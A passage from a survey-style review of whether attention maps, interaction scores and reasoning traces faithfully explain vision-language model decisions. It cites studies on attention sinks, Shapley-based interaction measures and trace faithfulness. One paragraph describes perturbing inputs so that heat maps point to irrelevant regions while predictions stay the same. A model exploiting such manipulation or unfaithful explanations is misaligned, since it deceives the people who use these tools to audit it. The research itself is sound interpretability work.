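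Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, in order of either attention weight or gradient, until the predicted class changed. They tested 16 combinations of network and dataset in which each hidden state also contained information from surrounding text. In every combination, the gradient order changed the class with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the weight order did. They concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

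### The reply, and what it leaves standing

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights was too unconstrained. It picked new weights separately for each text, without requiring that a trained network could produce them. In a real network, learned parameters compute the weights, and training adjusts those parameters together with all the others. They also rejected the demand that an explanation be unique, arguing that attention offers one explanation and that finding a second does not make the first false.

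They first checked whether the networks needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On one set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They excluded such datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention helped there.

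Next, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting point. For patients without diabetes, attention already varied widely between networks, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for these patients.

"Attention is not not Explanation" reports a test that moved an LSTM's attention weights into a simple network that processes each word without its context. On IMDB, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, compared with 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. The LSTM's attention had clearly picked out informative words.

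Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter looked for alternative weights that a network could really produce. They trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible, using the loss

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

where a larger λ puts more value on different attention. This was harder than changing the weights freely, but it worked. On IMDB, one such network matched the original's accuracy and kept its predictions within 0.014 on average, while its attention differed by 0.41 on a scale that ends at 0.69. When they pushed the difference further and moved the resulting weights into the simple network, its score fell to 0.70, well below what equal weights achieve.

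Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply shows that attention learned in the ordinary way is not arbitrary, but it does not show that the weights are faithful. Weights that help a second network are useful for the task, but the first network may still have depended on something else. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations, and their own experiment confirmed that trained networks with quite different attention can make nearly the same predictions. They thought this should concern anyone who wants the one true account of a decision, but not those who only want a plausible one.

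All these networks had one or two attention layers and one kind of input. A VLM has far more heads and takes images as well as text, so its weights might be more informative than theirs or less informative, depending on why attention weights are misleading. There are several separate reasons.

### A weight ignores the size of what it multiplies

If the tokens in the earlier three-token example had values of 0.1, 3 and 1, their attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 would yield contributions of about 0.07, 0.72 and 0.09. The second token would then supply about 80% of the total, although the attention map would not change.

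One remedy is to measure the length of the whole vector that a token contributes:

‖α x W‖

Here α is the weight, x is the hidden state of the token the head reads from, and W is the matrix the head applies to x. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, credits this kind of correction to Kobayashi and colleagues, who proposed it in 2020.

The correction makes a large difference in VLMs. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied attention sinks in ten recent VLMs. In four of them, at the layer where the sinks were strongest, a few sink patches took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image. They supplied only 3% to 16% of what the attention step passed on, measured by vector length, because their value vectors were small.

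Length is still an imperfect guide. Two tokens can contribute long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel out, and a long vector can point in a direction that has little effect on later layers. Comparisons between sensors need particular care because their encoders may produce vectors of different lengths. If a driving model's attention row covers both camera and radar tokens, a 70% share for the camera does not mean that 70% of the information came from the camera. AttnLRP partly addresses this objection by passing relevance through the values as well as the weights.

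### A hidden state mixes several parts of the input

Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM was the main problem, because each word's hidden state could contain information from every other word. They repeated their measurements on a network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. On IMDB, the average correlation between weights and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. On a set of puzzles that require combining two facts, it rose from 0.17 to 0.84.

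Serrano and Smith got a similar result by a different method. They had to remove far fewer items to change the predicted class in networks that processed each word alone than in LSTM-like networks. In the networks that processed each word alone, the attention weights also ranked the items about as well as the gradients did, or better. In the LSTM-like networks, the evidence from a few words had apparently spread over many hidden states, so losing one state made little difference. Attention weights seem to be a reasonable guide when each hidden state represents one piece of the input.

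That condition fails in a VLM, where information from different patches mixes first in the vision encoder and then in the language model. At the twentieth layer, a head that attends to a patch of road may be retrieving information about the pedestrian in the next patch. An attention map would highlight the road, and a viewer would reasonably conclude that the model had missed the pedestrian.

Attention rollout was an early reply to this objection, but it tracks the mixing with weights alone.

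### Some of the work happens outside attention

The small network in each layer transforms what attention has brought to a token. The shape of a person and the position of a kerb might reach the same token in layer 10, and a later step might combine them into something like "about to cross". An attention map could show where the shape and the position came from, but not the step that combined them. It also does not show what a token keeps from one layer to the next through the residual connection.

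Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, tried to measure this division of labour in 15 VLMs. They treated the hidden states at each layer as a table with one row per token and computed two quantities before and after each step.

The first measures novelty. It adds the share of the new table that lies in directions absent from the old one to the change in the table's effective rank, scaled by the table's size. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions along which the rows vary:

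effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the i-th direction (its singular value divided by the sum of them all). Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The second quantity measures mixing, as the change in how evenly each token's hidden state resembles all the others.

Attention scored 0.61 for mixing and 0.06 for novelty, and the model's encoding of token positions produces about that much novelty by itself. The small networks scored 0.02 for mixing and 0.21 for novelty. So attention mostly rearranges existing content, and most new content comes from steps that attention maps don't show.

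Attention can still matter for the answer. Xi and colleagues' measures cover all tokens together, so evidence that moves from a patch to the last token counts only as rearrangement. But the answer depends on the last token, which may have lacked the evidence it needed until then.

In their other, more damaging experiment, they replaced the learned attention scores in selected layers with patterns unrelated to the question, including random noise. LLaVA-1.5-7B then scored 75.0 instead of 74.4 on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if certain objects are in a picture, and 47.6 instead of 47.7 on RealWorldQA, which has questions about everyday scenes. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 86.5 to 87.5 on POPE and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with figures.

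Attention that random noise can replace is a poor candidate for an explanation by Wiegreffe and Pinter's own standard. But the noise replaced attention only in selected layers, starting at layer 18 in LLaVA-1.5. In the models that *CLAIM* examined, image and language merge mainly before that layer, so most of the visual evidence may already have reached the text. This objection is weaker for the Qwen model, where the replacement started at layer 1. Equal scores can also hide changes in the individual answers that an explanation is meant to account for.

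### Attention sinks

The top-left corner that dominated the average map of Qwen3-VL-8B was an extreme case of an attention sink. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), who also searched for object-locating heads, noticed in *See What You Are Told* that the same irrelevant patches, mostly in the background, received high attention in LLaVA-1.5 whichever word they examined, such as "knife" or "cup". This suggested that the cause lay in the patches themselves.

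In language models, some text tokens attract attention without contributing much, such as the marker at the start of a sequence. These tokens have very large values in certain fixed positions of the hidden state, which are positions 1415 and 2533 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Kang and colleagues found that the irrelevant image patches had very large values in the same two positions. They therefore classed a token as a sink when the larger of its two values there, ignoring the sign, was at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole hidden state.

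Blocking attention from text tokens to the visual sinks hardly changed performance, but blocking attention to the same number of randomly chosen patches caused a significant drop. A faithful map should produce the opposite result in a deletion test.

Kang and colleagues then tried to use the wasted attention. In selected heads, they took 60% of the attention on visual and textual sinks and divided it among the other image patches in proportion to the attention each already had. For example, a head might give 0.5 to a text sink, 0.2 to a visual sink, 0.15 and 0.05 to two ordinary patches, and 0.1 to a word. The procedure takes 0.42 from the sinks and raises the two patches to about 0.47 and 0.16, while the word stays at 0.1.

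This improved results on every benchmark Kang and colleagues tried, usually by a little. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, which asks questions about photographs, and from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, which uses pictures taken by blind people. When they applied the same change to every head instead of only the selected ones, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero. They think some heads have functions unrelated to the image. If so, a head may attend to a sink when nothing relevant to its function is present. A large weight there would then indicate that the head is taking in little information, nearly the opposite of what the map suggests.

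Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in the keys instead. They defined a visual sink as a patch that receives at least 100 times the average attention and lies outside the object in question. The length of the hidden state, a cruder measure related to Kang and colleagues' criterion, identified sinks in some model families but not in others. The direction of the key identified them in all seven models with strong sinks. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average image key, the sinks' keys pointed in much the same direction as the key of the main text sink. A key in that direction gets a high score with almost any query, so the patch attracts attention whatever the user asks.

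Changing a patch's key can also turn it into a sink. In four models, eight randomly chosen patches took 91% to 97% of the attention within the image as soon as they were given the text sink's key. Random keys of the same length drew at most 9%. A patch can therefore become the brightest spot on the map without any change to its visual content.

To remove sinks, Zhang and colleagues shifted each sink's key back to the typical value along that one direction. They did not change the queries or values, and they tested the effect on V\* Bench. The table shows how often the brightest patch lay on the correct object before and after the change, and how often the model kept its answer.

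| Model | Brightest patch on the object, before | After | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 41% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 72% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% | 16% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1% | 0% | 85% |

In the first four models, the map changed drastically but the answers hardly changed. The object became the brightest spot without gaining any attention, because the attention held by the brighter sinks went back to the text sink. This is much stronger evidence than the alternative weights of 2019, because the edit targets one identified cause and the model computes the new weights itself.

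Forcing the freed attention onto the image raised attention to the object by up to 2.6 times but did not improve accuracy. Kang and colleagues did report gains, but they used different models and moved attention only in heads they had selected, which may explain the disagreement.

Gemma-4 is an exception. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, and the question's tokens are often too far from the text sink to attend to it. A few image patches act as sinks instead, but their values are normal in size, and removing them changes the output. A bright background patch may therefore be almost irrelevant in one model and influential in another, even though it looks the same on both maps.

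*To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) also disputes that sinks are empty. It reports that sinks from the vision encoder carry important high-level information about the image, and that models perform better when they use it. This need not contradict the removal experiments, since different models may have different kinds of sink. But the heat map can still mislead. If a patch of sky holds a summary of the whole street, attending to it may help the model, but a viewer will still think that the sky itself mattered.

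### Changing the map without changing the prediction

A further objection is that heat maps can be deliberately manipulated. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) showed that someone can shift a model's heat maps to irrelevant parts of an image, without changing the model's prediction or parameters, by altering the input too slightly for people to notice. Ordinary attacks designed to cause wrong predictions did not shift the maps this way, even when they altered the input much more.

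Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection does not apply here, because nobody has detached the attention from the model that computes it. Heat maps could mislead someone who uses them to check a system, even though the system's outputs are correct.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* mainly covers CLIP-type models, which score how well an image matches a text and do not write answers. It also uses only three collections of ordinary images, so the result may not carry over to a chat assistant or a driving model with several sensors. Babadi and Karimipour tested several explanation methods, so their criticism applies more to heat maps in general than to attention weights. An unchanged prediction also does not prove that the model still relied on the same region. It could have reached the same answer from a different part of the altered image, in which case the new map might be less wrong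 than it looks.

### What the critics want instead

The critics want explanations based on interventions, in which someone changes part of the input or the model and observes the effect on the output. *AnswerMap* argues that without an intervention, nothing directly ties an attention weight to the answer.

Interventions at different points test different things. Jain and Wallace left a word out of the text, which tests whether the output depends on that word by any route. Serrano and Smith set weights to zero after the model had mixed information from different words, so they tested dependence on hidden states rather than words. The knockout behind WISH leaves indirect routes open, so a driving model might still brake after a knockout even if the pedestrian was the only reason to brake.

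A complete test of an explanation is rarely possible. Serrano and Smith describe the ideal explanation as the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision, but finding that set for certain may require trying every combination. Twenty sentences have about a million combinations, and an image with hundreds of patches has far more. Practical methods therefore rely on shortcuts such as gradients, which are only estimates. Jain and Wallace warned against treating gradients, or even the effect of leaving out single words, as the truth about what mattered.

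They also saw promise in hard attention, in which a model selects a few words and makes its prediction from those alone. Words outside the selection then cannot affect the prediction directly. But the part of the model that makes the selection may still have processed the whole text, so the choice of words also needs explaining.

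## The case that an explanation must show how the inputs work together

The interventions that critics of attention recommend usually change one input at a time. In a multimodal model, the effect of such a change depends on what the other inputs contain. Liang's thesis gives the example of sarcasm, which a listener recognises from a clash between the words and the voice. A heat map over the transcript might mark the word "great", and one over the recording might mark a flat tone, but neither the word nor the tone is sarcastic by itself. Researchers who hold the third position conclude that an explanation of a decision based on fused inputs must show how those inputs combined.

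### Three principles and six challenges

Much of the vocabulary comes from the 2022 survey by Liang and colleagues, which starts from three principles. Modalities are heterogeneous, meaning they differ in structure, noise and how much they reveal about a task. They are connected because they share information, as the word "dog" and a photograph of a dog do. They also interact, meaning something new arises when a model uses them together.

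The survey distinguishes connections, which exist in the data whether or not a model processes it, from interactions, which arise only when a model combines the modalities to reach a result. An attention weight between the word "dog" and the image patch containing the dog may reflect a connection, but it does not show what the model did with the pair.

From these principles, Liang and colleagues derive six challenges for the field:

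- representation: merging or coordinating information from several modalities inside a model
- alignment: finding which elements of one modality correspond to which elements of another
- reasoning: combining evidence, usually in several steps, to reach a conclusion
- generation: producing text, images or other raw data
- transference: using knowledge from one modality to help with another
- quantification: measuring what the modalities contribute and how they interact

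Explanations mainly concern reasoning and quantification. For reasoning, an explanation should lay out the intermediate steps. The survey lists attention maps, symbols and language as forms these steps can take, and calls them human-interpretable "to a certain extent". It treats the challenge as unsolved because the number of possible combinations of elements grows exponentially and many never occur in training. An explanation of how a model combined one question with one image may therefore reveal little about how it combines another pair.

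A quantitative explanation should measure which modality mattered and what kind of interaction occurred. Researchers have not agreed on which phenomena such an explanation should capture, or how to check that it captures them accurately. Both problems are worse for modalities that people cannot easily look at. Most people can judge whether a heat map over a photograph is sensible, but few can judge one over a radar return.

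### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Information theory offers one way to define the kinds of interaction. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y on average. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the information that several sources give about a target into separate parts. For two inputs, this partial information decomposition is

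I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundancy, the information about Y that both inputs carry. U₁ and U₂ are unique information, which only one input carries. S is synergy, the information that appears only when both inputs are available.

Two examples with a single bit show the extremes. If X₁ and X₂ are both copies of Y, either one determines Y, so R is 1 and the other parts are 0. If X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips and Y is 1 exactly when they differ (the exclusive-or function), neither flip alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it, so S is 1 and the other parts are 0.

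Two separate heat maps cannot distinguish these cases. A good map marks both bits for a network that computes their exclusive-or and for one that averages two copies of the same bit, because each network uses both bits. But if one bit is lost, only the second network can still answer correctly.

The decomposition is hard to compute because ordinary measurements do not determine it. The first input alone provides R + U₁, the second alone provides R + U₂, and the two together provide the full sum, so there are three equations for four unknowns. The last two rows of this table have the same three measurements but different values for the four parts.

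| Answer Y | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit, copied in both inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One bit, exclusive-or of the inputs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two bits, one from each input | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two bits, one copied and one exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers therefore have to define one of the parts, and their definitions differ. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking, for each possible value of Y, the smaller of the amounts of information that the two inputs provide about it, and then averaging these amounts. In the third row, each input provides one bit about every value, so their formula gives a redundancy of one bit, although the inputs share no information.

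The table follows a later definition, which Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, brought to multimodal models. It assumes that redundancy and unique information depend only on how each input relates to Y by itself. The calculation keeps those two relations fixed, varies the link between the inputs, and looks for the arrangement in which they jointly reveal the least about Y. Synergy is whatever the real data contain beyond that minimum:

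S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − min I′(X₁,X₂;Y)

where I′ is the information under one of the allowed arrangements. In the exclusive-or case, each input alone is unrelated to Y, so the minimum is 0 and the synergy is 1.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues estimated these quantities for real datasets. Synergy made up 75% of the information in VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, and 83% in CLEVR, which asks about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The VQA 2.0 figure is plausible because the dataset pairs the same question with different images so that the question alone would not give away the answer. The amounts are less reliable than the ranking. On artificial data with 0.56 bits of pure synergy, the two estimation methods gave only 0.14 and 0.15 bits of synergy, and 0.07 and 0.11 bits of redundancy when there was none.

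The same study applied the decomposition to the predictions of ten kinds of fusion model. On average, the models captured 0.41 bits of redundancy, 0.37 of unique information and 0.21 of synergy, so synergy was the hardest to learn. When the researchers removed one modality, the drop in performance correlated strongly with that modality's unique information (0.8). Where there was almost no unique information, the drop correlated with synergy (0.73) but hardly at all with redundancy (0.01). An explanation based on removing one modality will therefore tend to miss evidence that both modalities contain.

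All these figures are averages over a dataset. They can show that a driving model usually needs its camera and LiDAR together, but not why it braked on one occasion. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) describes measuring interactions in single examples as an open issue and proposes a method for it.

### An interaction score for one decision

A simpler measure, from cooperative game theory, does apply to a single decision. It treats the image and the text as two players and compares the model's output f with both, one or neither of them present:

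interaction = f(both) − f(image) − f(text) + f(neither)

If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with both inputs and 0.5 with neither, the score depends on the probability it gives that answer with only one input.

| Both | Image alone | Text alone | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

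In the first row, neither input helps without the other. In the second, each adds 0.2 whether or not the other is present. In the third, either input is enough, and adding the other makes no difference.

The score counts synergy as positive and redundancy as negative, so a zero can mean either that the inputs contributed independently or that synergy and redundancy cancelled out. The last two rows of the earlier table show the same ambiguity in bits, where R − S is 0 in both. The main advantage of partial information decomposition over the simpler score is that it separates the two quantities.

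The score also depends on the scale. Probabilities cannot rise above 1, so two helpful inputs may seem to add less together than they do separately because little room is left. Measuring the second row in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), changes the score from 0 to about +0.5, so the inputs now seem to reinforce each other even though the model has not changed.

### Earlier tools: EMAP, MM-SHAP and MultiViz

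Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, asked how well a model would do if its inputs could not interact. Their method, EMAP, finds the closest approximation to the model in which the text and the image each contribute a fixed amount to the score. It runs the model on every text in a dataset with every image, including pairs that do not belong together, and computes

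EMAP(t, v) = average for text t + average for image v − average for all pairs

where each average is over the model's scores. Consider two texts and two images, with a score of 1 for a matching pair and 0 for a mismatch. Every average is 0.5, so EMAP gives every pair 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the ability to recognise a match is gone. If the model only added up separate contributions from text and image, EMAP would reproduce its scores exactly.

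On VQA 2.0, EMAP cut the accuracy of LXMERT, the two-stream model that Chefer and colleagues also studied, from 70.3% to 40.5%. On GQA, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 41.0%. Interactions were clearly important on both datasets. The inputs' separate contributions also helped, since always giving the most common answer would have scored only 23.4% on VQA 2.0 and 18.1% on GQA.

The results were different for seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. In many cases, removing the interactions reduced accuracy little or not at all, even when a model capable of using them had outperformed a simpler one. Hessel and Lee therefore warned that a better score for a more powerful fusion model is poor evidence that it combines its inputs in a more interesting way.

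EMAP tests whether interactions improve accuracy across a dataset, but it does not identify which parts of the image and text interacted. It also depends on odd inputs, such as a question about a bus paired with a photograph of a kitchen. The number of runs grows with the square of the dataset's size, so a sample of 500 examples needs 250,000 runs.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, measured each modality's share of a single prediction. They objected to measuring an image's importance by how much accuracy drops when the image is removed. If a model relies on the image and gets the answer wrong, it will probably still be wrong without the image, so accuracy doesn't drop and the image appears to have played no part.

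MM-SHAP uses Shapley values, which divide the result of a joint effort among the players. A player's value is the average amount it adds when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the players could arrive. MM-SHAP calculates a value φ for each word and image patch, drops the signs, and adds up the values within each modality:

text share = Σ|φ| for text / (Σ|φ| for text + Σ|φ| for image)

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether vision-language models rely more on text or on images. Parcalabescu and Frank found that this varies by model. CLIP relied on both about equally, LXMERT relied more on images, and ALBEF relied more on text.

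A share is not an interaction, however. With just two players, the image's Shapley value is

½[f(image) − f(neither)] + ½[f(both) − f(text)]

In the three cases above, this gives ½(0) + ½(0.4), ½(0.2) + ½(0.2) and ½(0.4) + ½(0). The result is 0.2 each time, and the same holds for the text. MM-SHAP would give an even split for a model that needs both inputs, for one that adds them up, and for one that needs only one of them, no matter which. The same weakness affects Shapley values that divide a driving decision among sensors.

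MultiViz, a visualisation tool that Liang and others developed in 2022, shows in four stages how important each modality is, which elements of different modalities interact, what the model's internal features represent, and how the model combines those features into a prediction. In the user study, people used these displays to predict a model's outputs, name the concepts behind its features and diagnose its errors. Predicting outputs is a reasonable test, since a misleading display should make a model harder to predict. But users can also predict a correct answer by working it out themselves, so the test is more informative when the model is wrong.

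### Interactions between patches and words

More recent methods apply the interaction score to individual pairs, such as the word "pedestrian" and one patch of the image. The effect of a pair depends on which other patches and words the model receives, so the Shapley interaction index takes a weighted average of the four-term score over every possible selection of them. A large positive result means that, on average, the joint effect of the patch and the word is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

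Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, point out that an exact calculation of an interaction index needs twice as many model runs for every extra patch or word. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so a ten-word question (counting one token per word) would take about 2⁵⁸⁶ runs. Researchers have used methods based on these indices, including FIxLIP, to explain early models such as ViLT and CLIP. Ky and colleagues left FIxLIP and a similar method, MultiSHAP, out of their comparison of explanations for newer VLMs because the calculations would have been intractable.

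Grouping the inputs makes the problem manageable. When Ky and colleagues combined patches and words into a small number of players, an exact calculation took an average of 281 seconds for one image and question. A further approximation took 11 seconds, and they based a benchmark of explanation methods on it. Eleven seconds is fast enough for research but slow for routine use. Grouping also loses detail. If a pedestrian and a traffic light are in the same group, the score cannot show which of them interacted with the question.

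### The argument against explaining each modality alone

Agarwal (2025) makes the most direct case for this position in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, urging researchers to stop relying on explanations of one modality at a time. In the paper's central example, which is hypothetical, a model receives a chest X-ray and a written report and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. A clinician sees no sign of pneumonia in the X-ray. A heat map marks parts of the lungs, and a separate map of the report marks phrases such as "common cold". The two maps together suggest that the model weighed both sources, but it ignored the X-ray and relied on the report.

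The example makes a strong case against placing two heat maps side by side, but the problem can be exposed without measuring interaction. Replacing the X-ray with another patient's and finding that the diagnosis stays the same would be enough. Interaction scores are needed when both sources matter and the question is whether the model compared them or only added up their separate contributions.

Agarwal proposes three requirements for a multimodal explanation. The first links it to the model's dependence on each modality. Replace modality m with a neutral input, and let Δf be the change in the model's output and ΔE the change in the explanation for m. Then, for some constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0,

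ΔE ≥ αΔf − β

If removing the X-ray changes the output a great deal, the explanation for the X-ray must change as well. Agarwal also wants the explanation to stay the same when an unused modality is removed, but the formula does not enforce this. When Δf is 0, the formula only requires ΔE to be at least −β, which is always true, so the misleading map of the ignored X-ray would pass. Excluding it would require an upper limit on ΔE.

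The second requirement is that the marked parts of each modality be both sufficient and necessary for the output while the other modalities stay intact. This requirement suits synergistic inputs but is too strict for redundant ones. If camera and LiDAR both detect a pedestrian, removing the evidence from one sensor may not change the output, so even a perfect explanation can fail the necessity test unless the test removes the evidence from both sensors at once.

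The third requirement is stability, which means that if a small change to one input does not affect the output, it should barely affect the explanation of any input. Agarwal gives the example of a captioning model that describes a white dog beside a bicycle. After a slight change to the image, the caption is the same, but a concept-based explanation now ranks "memes" above "puppy" and "labrador". Stability is necessary for trust in an explanation but not sufficient, because a map that never changes is perfectly stable.

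### How much present models use the image

The X-ray example raises the question of how often real models answer from text alone. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open VLMs with complete, damaged and missing images. On POPE, the test of whether certain objects are in a picture, the models scored 94% to 98% with the image and 50% to 57% without it. Since the answer is always yes or no, most of the models did no better than guessing when the image was missing.

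Text alone was more useful on A-OKVQA, whose questions also call for general knowledge. Without the image, accuracy fell from 77–90% to 38–51%. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. Three of the models scored 47%, which is what a model would get if it knew 29% of the answers and guessed the rest.

When Lan and colleagues removed the image and added "unknown" as an option, six of the seven models practically never chose it, and the seventh chose it only 11% of the time.

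Damaging the images had surprisingly little effect: the models still scored 76% to 81% on POPE with three quarters of the picture blacked out. Lan and colleagues then blacked out only the object in question, in pictures that contained it. The models still answered that it was there in 67% to 94% of cases. The remaining outline may partly explain this, because a black shape in the outline of a bicycle still looks like a bicycle. Replacing the object with an unrelated one is a better test, and the six models tested still answered that the original object was there in 27% to 63% of cases.

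In these cases, the models probably inferred the object from the rest of the scene, as a person might expect a refrigerator in a kitchen. They still used the image, and an interaction score for whole modalities would confirm this. If a model without the question also guesses correctly half the time, the score for an accuracy of 95% is 0.95 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.45, which suggests strong synergy between image and question. But the score does not show whether the model used the object or the kitchen around it. That requires scores for individual regions, which take more computation.

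### Absent inputs, third sensors and human readers

Any method that compares a model's output with and without an input needs something to put in place of the missing input. MM-SHAP sets image patches to black and replaces words with a mask token. Ky and colleagues use a heavily blurred or blank image. EMAP avoids blank inputs by averaging over other real images and texts, but many of the resulting image-text pairs make no sense.

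Choosing how to switch off a sensor is especially difficult for a car. A black camera frame resembles night, and a LiDAR sweep with no returns may look like an empty road. The model then receives evidence that nothing is there, instead of no evidence. Suppose that a car brakes with a probability of 0.9 when both sensors show a pedestrian, 0.7 with either alone and 0.5 with neither. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0. If the empty sweep suggests a clear road, the probability might fall to 0.5 with the camera alone and to 0.4 with neither. The interaction is then 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.4 = +0.1, and the sensors appear slightly synergistic because of how the engineer switched off the LiDAR.

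A third sensor also complicates the theory. Williams and Beer's scheme divides information into four parts for two sources and 18 for three. One of the 18 is information available both from radar alone and from camera and LiDAR together, which makes it both redundant and synergistic. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that one way of defining the parts for two sources does not extend to the 18-part scheme. *Shared Information* (2012) reports that giving every part a plausible value is difficult even in a simple exclusive-or example. Researchers can still measure interactions between pairs of a car's three sensors, but they have no agreed way to divide up all the information.

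Even correct scores may be of little use to someone who wants an explanation. A ten-word question about an image with 576 patches has 5,760 word-and-patch pairs, each with a positive or negative score. A heat map can show the scores for one word at a time, but the reader then has to combine ten maps to see the interaction.

It is also uncertain whether people can judge these categories reliably. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) defines information as redundant if each modality and the combination lead to similar predictions, and synergistic if the combination changes the prediction that either modality would give alone. Liang, Cheng and colleagues had three people rate 50 examples from each of several datasets. Overall agreement was about 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For humour and sarcasm, however, agreement on whether the evidence was in the language alone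 or in the combination of language and video was slightly below zero.

Agarwal recommends asking clinicians and other users which forms of multimodal explanation they understand, and suggests one that would need no scores, a sentence of the form "because the image shows X and the text says Y".

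## The case for explanations in words

Agarwal's suggested sentence contains the word "because", which has no counterpart in a heat map. A map can show where the evidence was but not why it led to the decision. Supporters of explanations in words think this limit comes from the format itself, so better methods of tracing attention could not remove it.

### What a heat map cannot express

A heat map gives each place in the input one number. Suppose a car stops at a junction and its map highlights the traffic light. The highlight fits the rule "the light is red, so stop", but it would look the same if the car stopped at every traffic light whatever its colour.

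Comparisons, counts and negations are also hard to show on a map. A model needs all the bars in a chart to judge whether one is the shortest, so a good map highlights all of them whichever way the model decides. A map of six spheres looks the same whether the model counted five or six. If a car turns because no cyclist is coming, the evidence is an empty lane, and highlighting it tells the viewer very little. An interaction score can show that two bars mattered jointly, but not which one the model judged longer.

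*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim et al., 2026) gives an example from geometry. Two lines cross, one angle is 50°, and the question asks for the angle opposite it, which is also 50°. Two VLMs answered 130° because their written reasoning treated the angles as neighbours on a straight line, which add up to 180°. The mistake is obvious in the text, but an attention map that highlighted the two angles would have looked correct.

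A rule stated in words also covers other cases. "The light is red, so stop" implies that the car would have driven on if the light had been green, and an engineer can check this. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add that explanations in words are accessible and that users can ask follow-up questions about them.

These advantages matter little if the words are unfaithful. When a model explains an answer it has already given, it can make up a plausible reason. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, is more likely to be faithful, because each word becomes part of the input for the next and can influence the answer. But the image stays in the input too, so the model can still reach its answer without relying on the trace.

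### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues studied 18 VLMs from the Qwen-VL and InternVL families on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and general science. Twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason at length, and the other six were reasoning-trained. The researchers cut off each reasoning trace after every step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability it gave to each option.

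The models often settled on an answer early, and later steps mostly made them more confident in it, whether it was right or wrong. In a check with no limit on trace length, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct had typically settled on its correct answers before writing anything, with a median of 0 steps before the answer stopped changing. For the reasoning-trained version, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the median was 6 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones. Not every reasoning-trained model settled on correct answers later, since InternVL3.5-8B also had a median of 0 for them.

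To measure whether the trace improved the answers, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues calculated a net gain:

net gain = share of wrong first answers that the trace corrects − share of right first answers that it spoils

They published the underlying counts for the two Qwen models on 436 geometry problems. In one version of the problems, the text repeats most of what the diagram shows, and in another, the whole problem is inside the image.

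| Version | Model | Right before the trace | Right after it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text and diagram | Instruct | 62% | 78% | 0.48 |
| Full text and diagram | Thinking | 29% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Image only | Instruct | 35% | 58% | 0.21 |
| Image only | Thinking | 25% | 58% | 0.35 |

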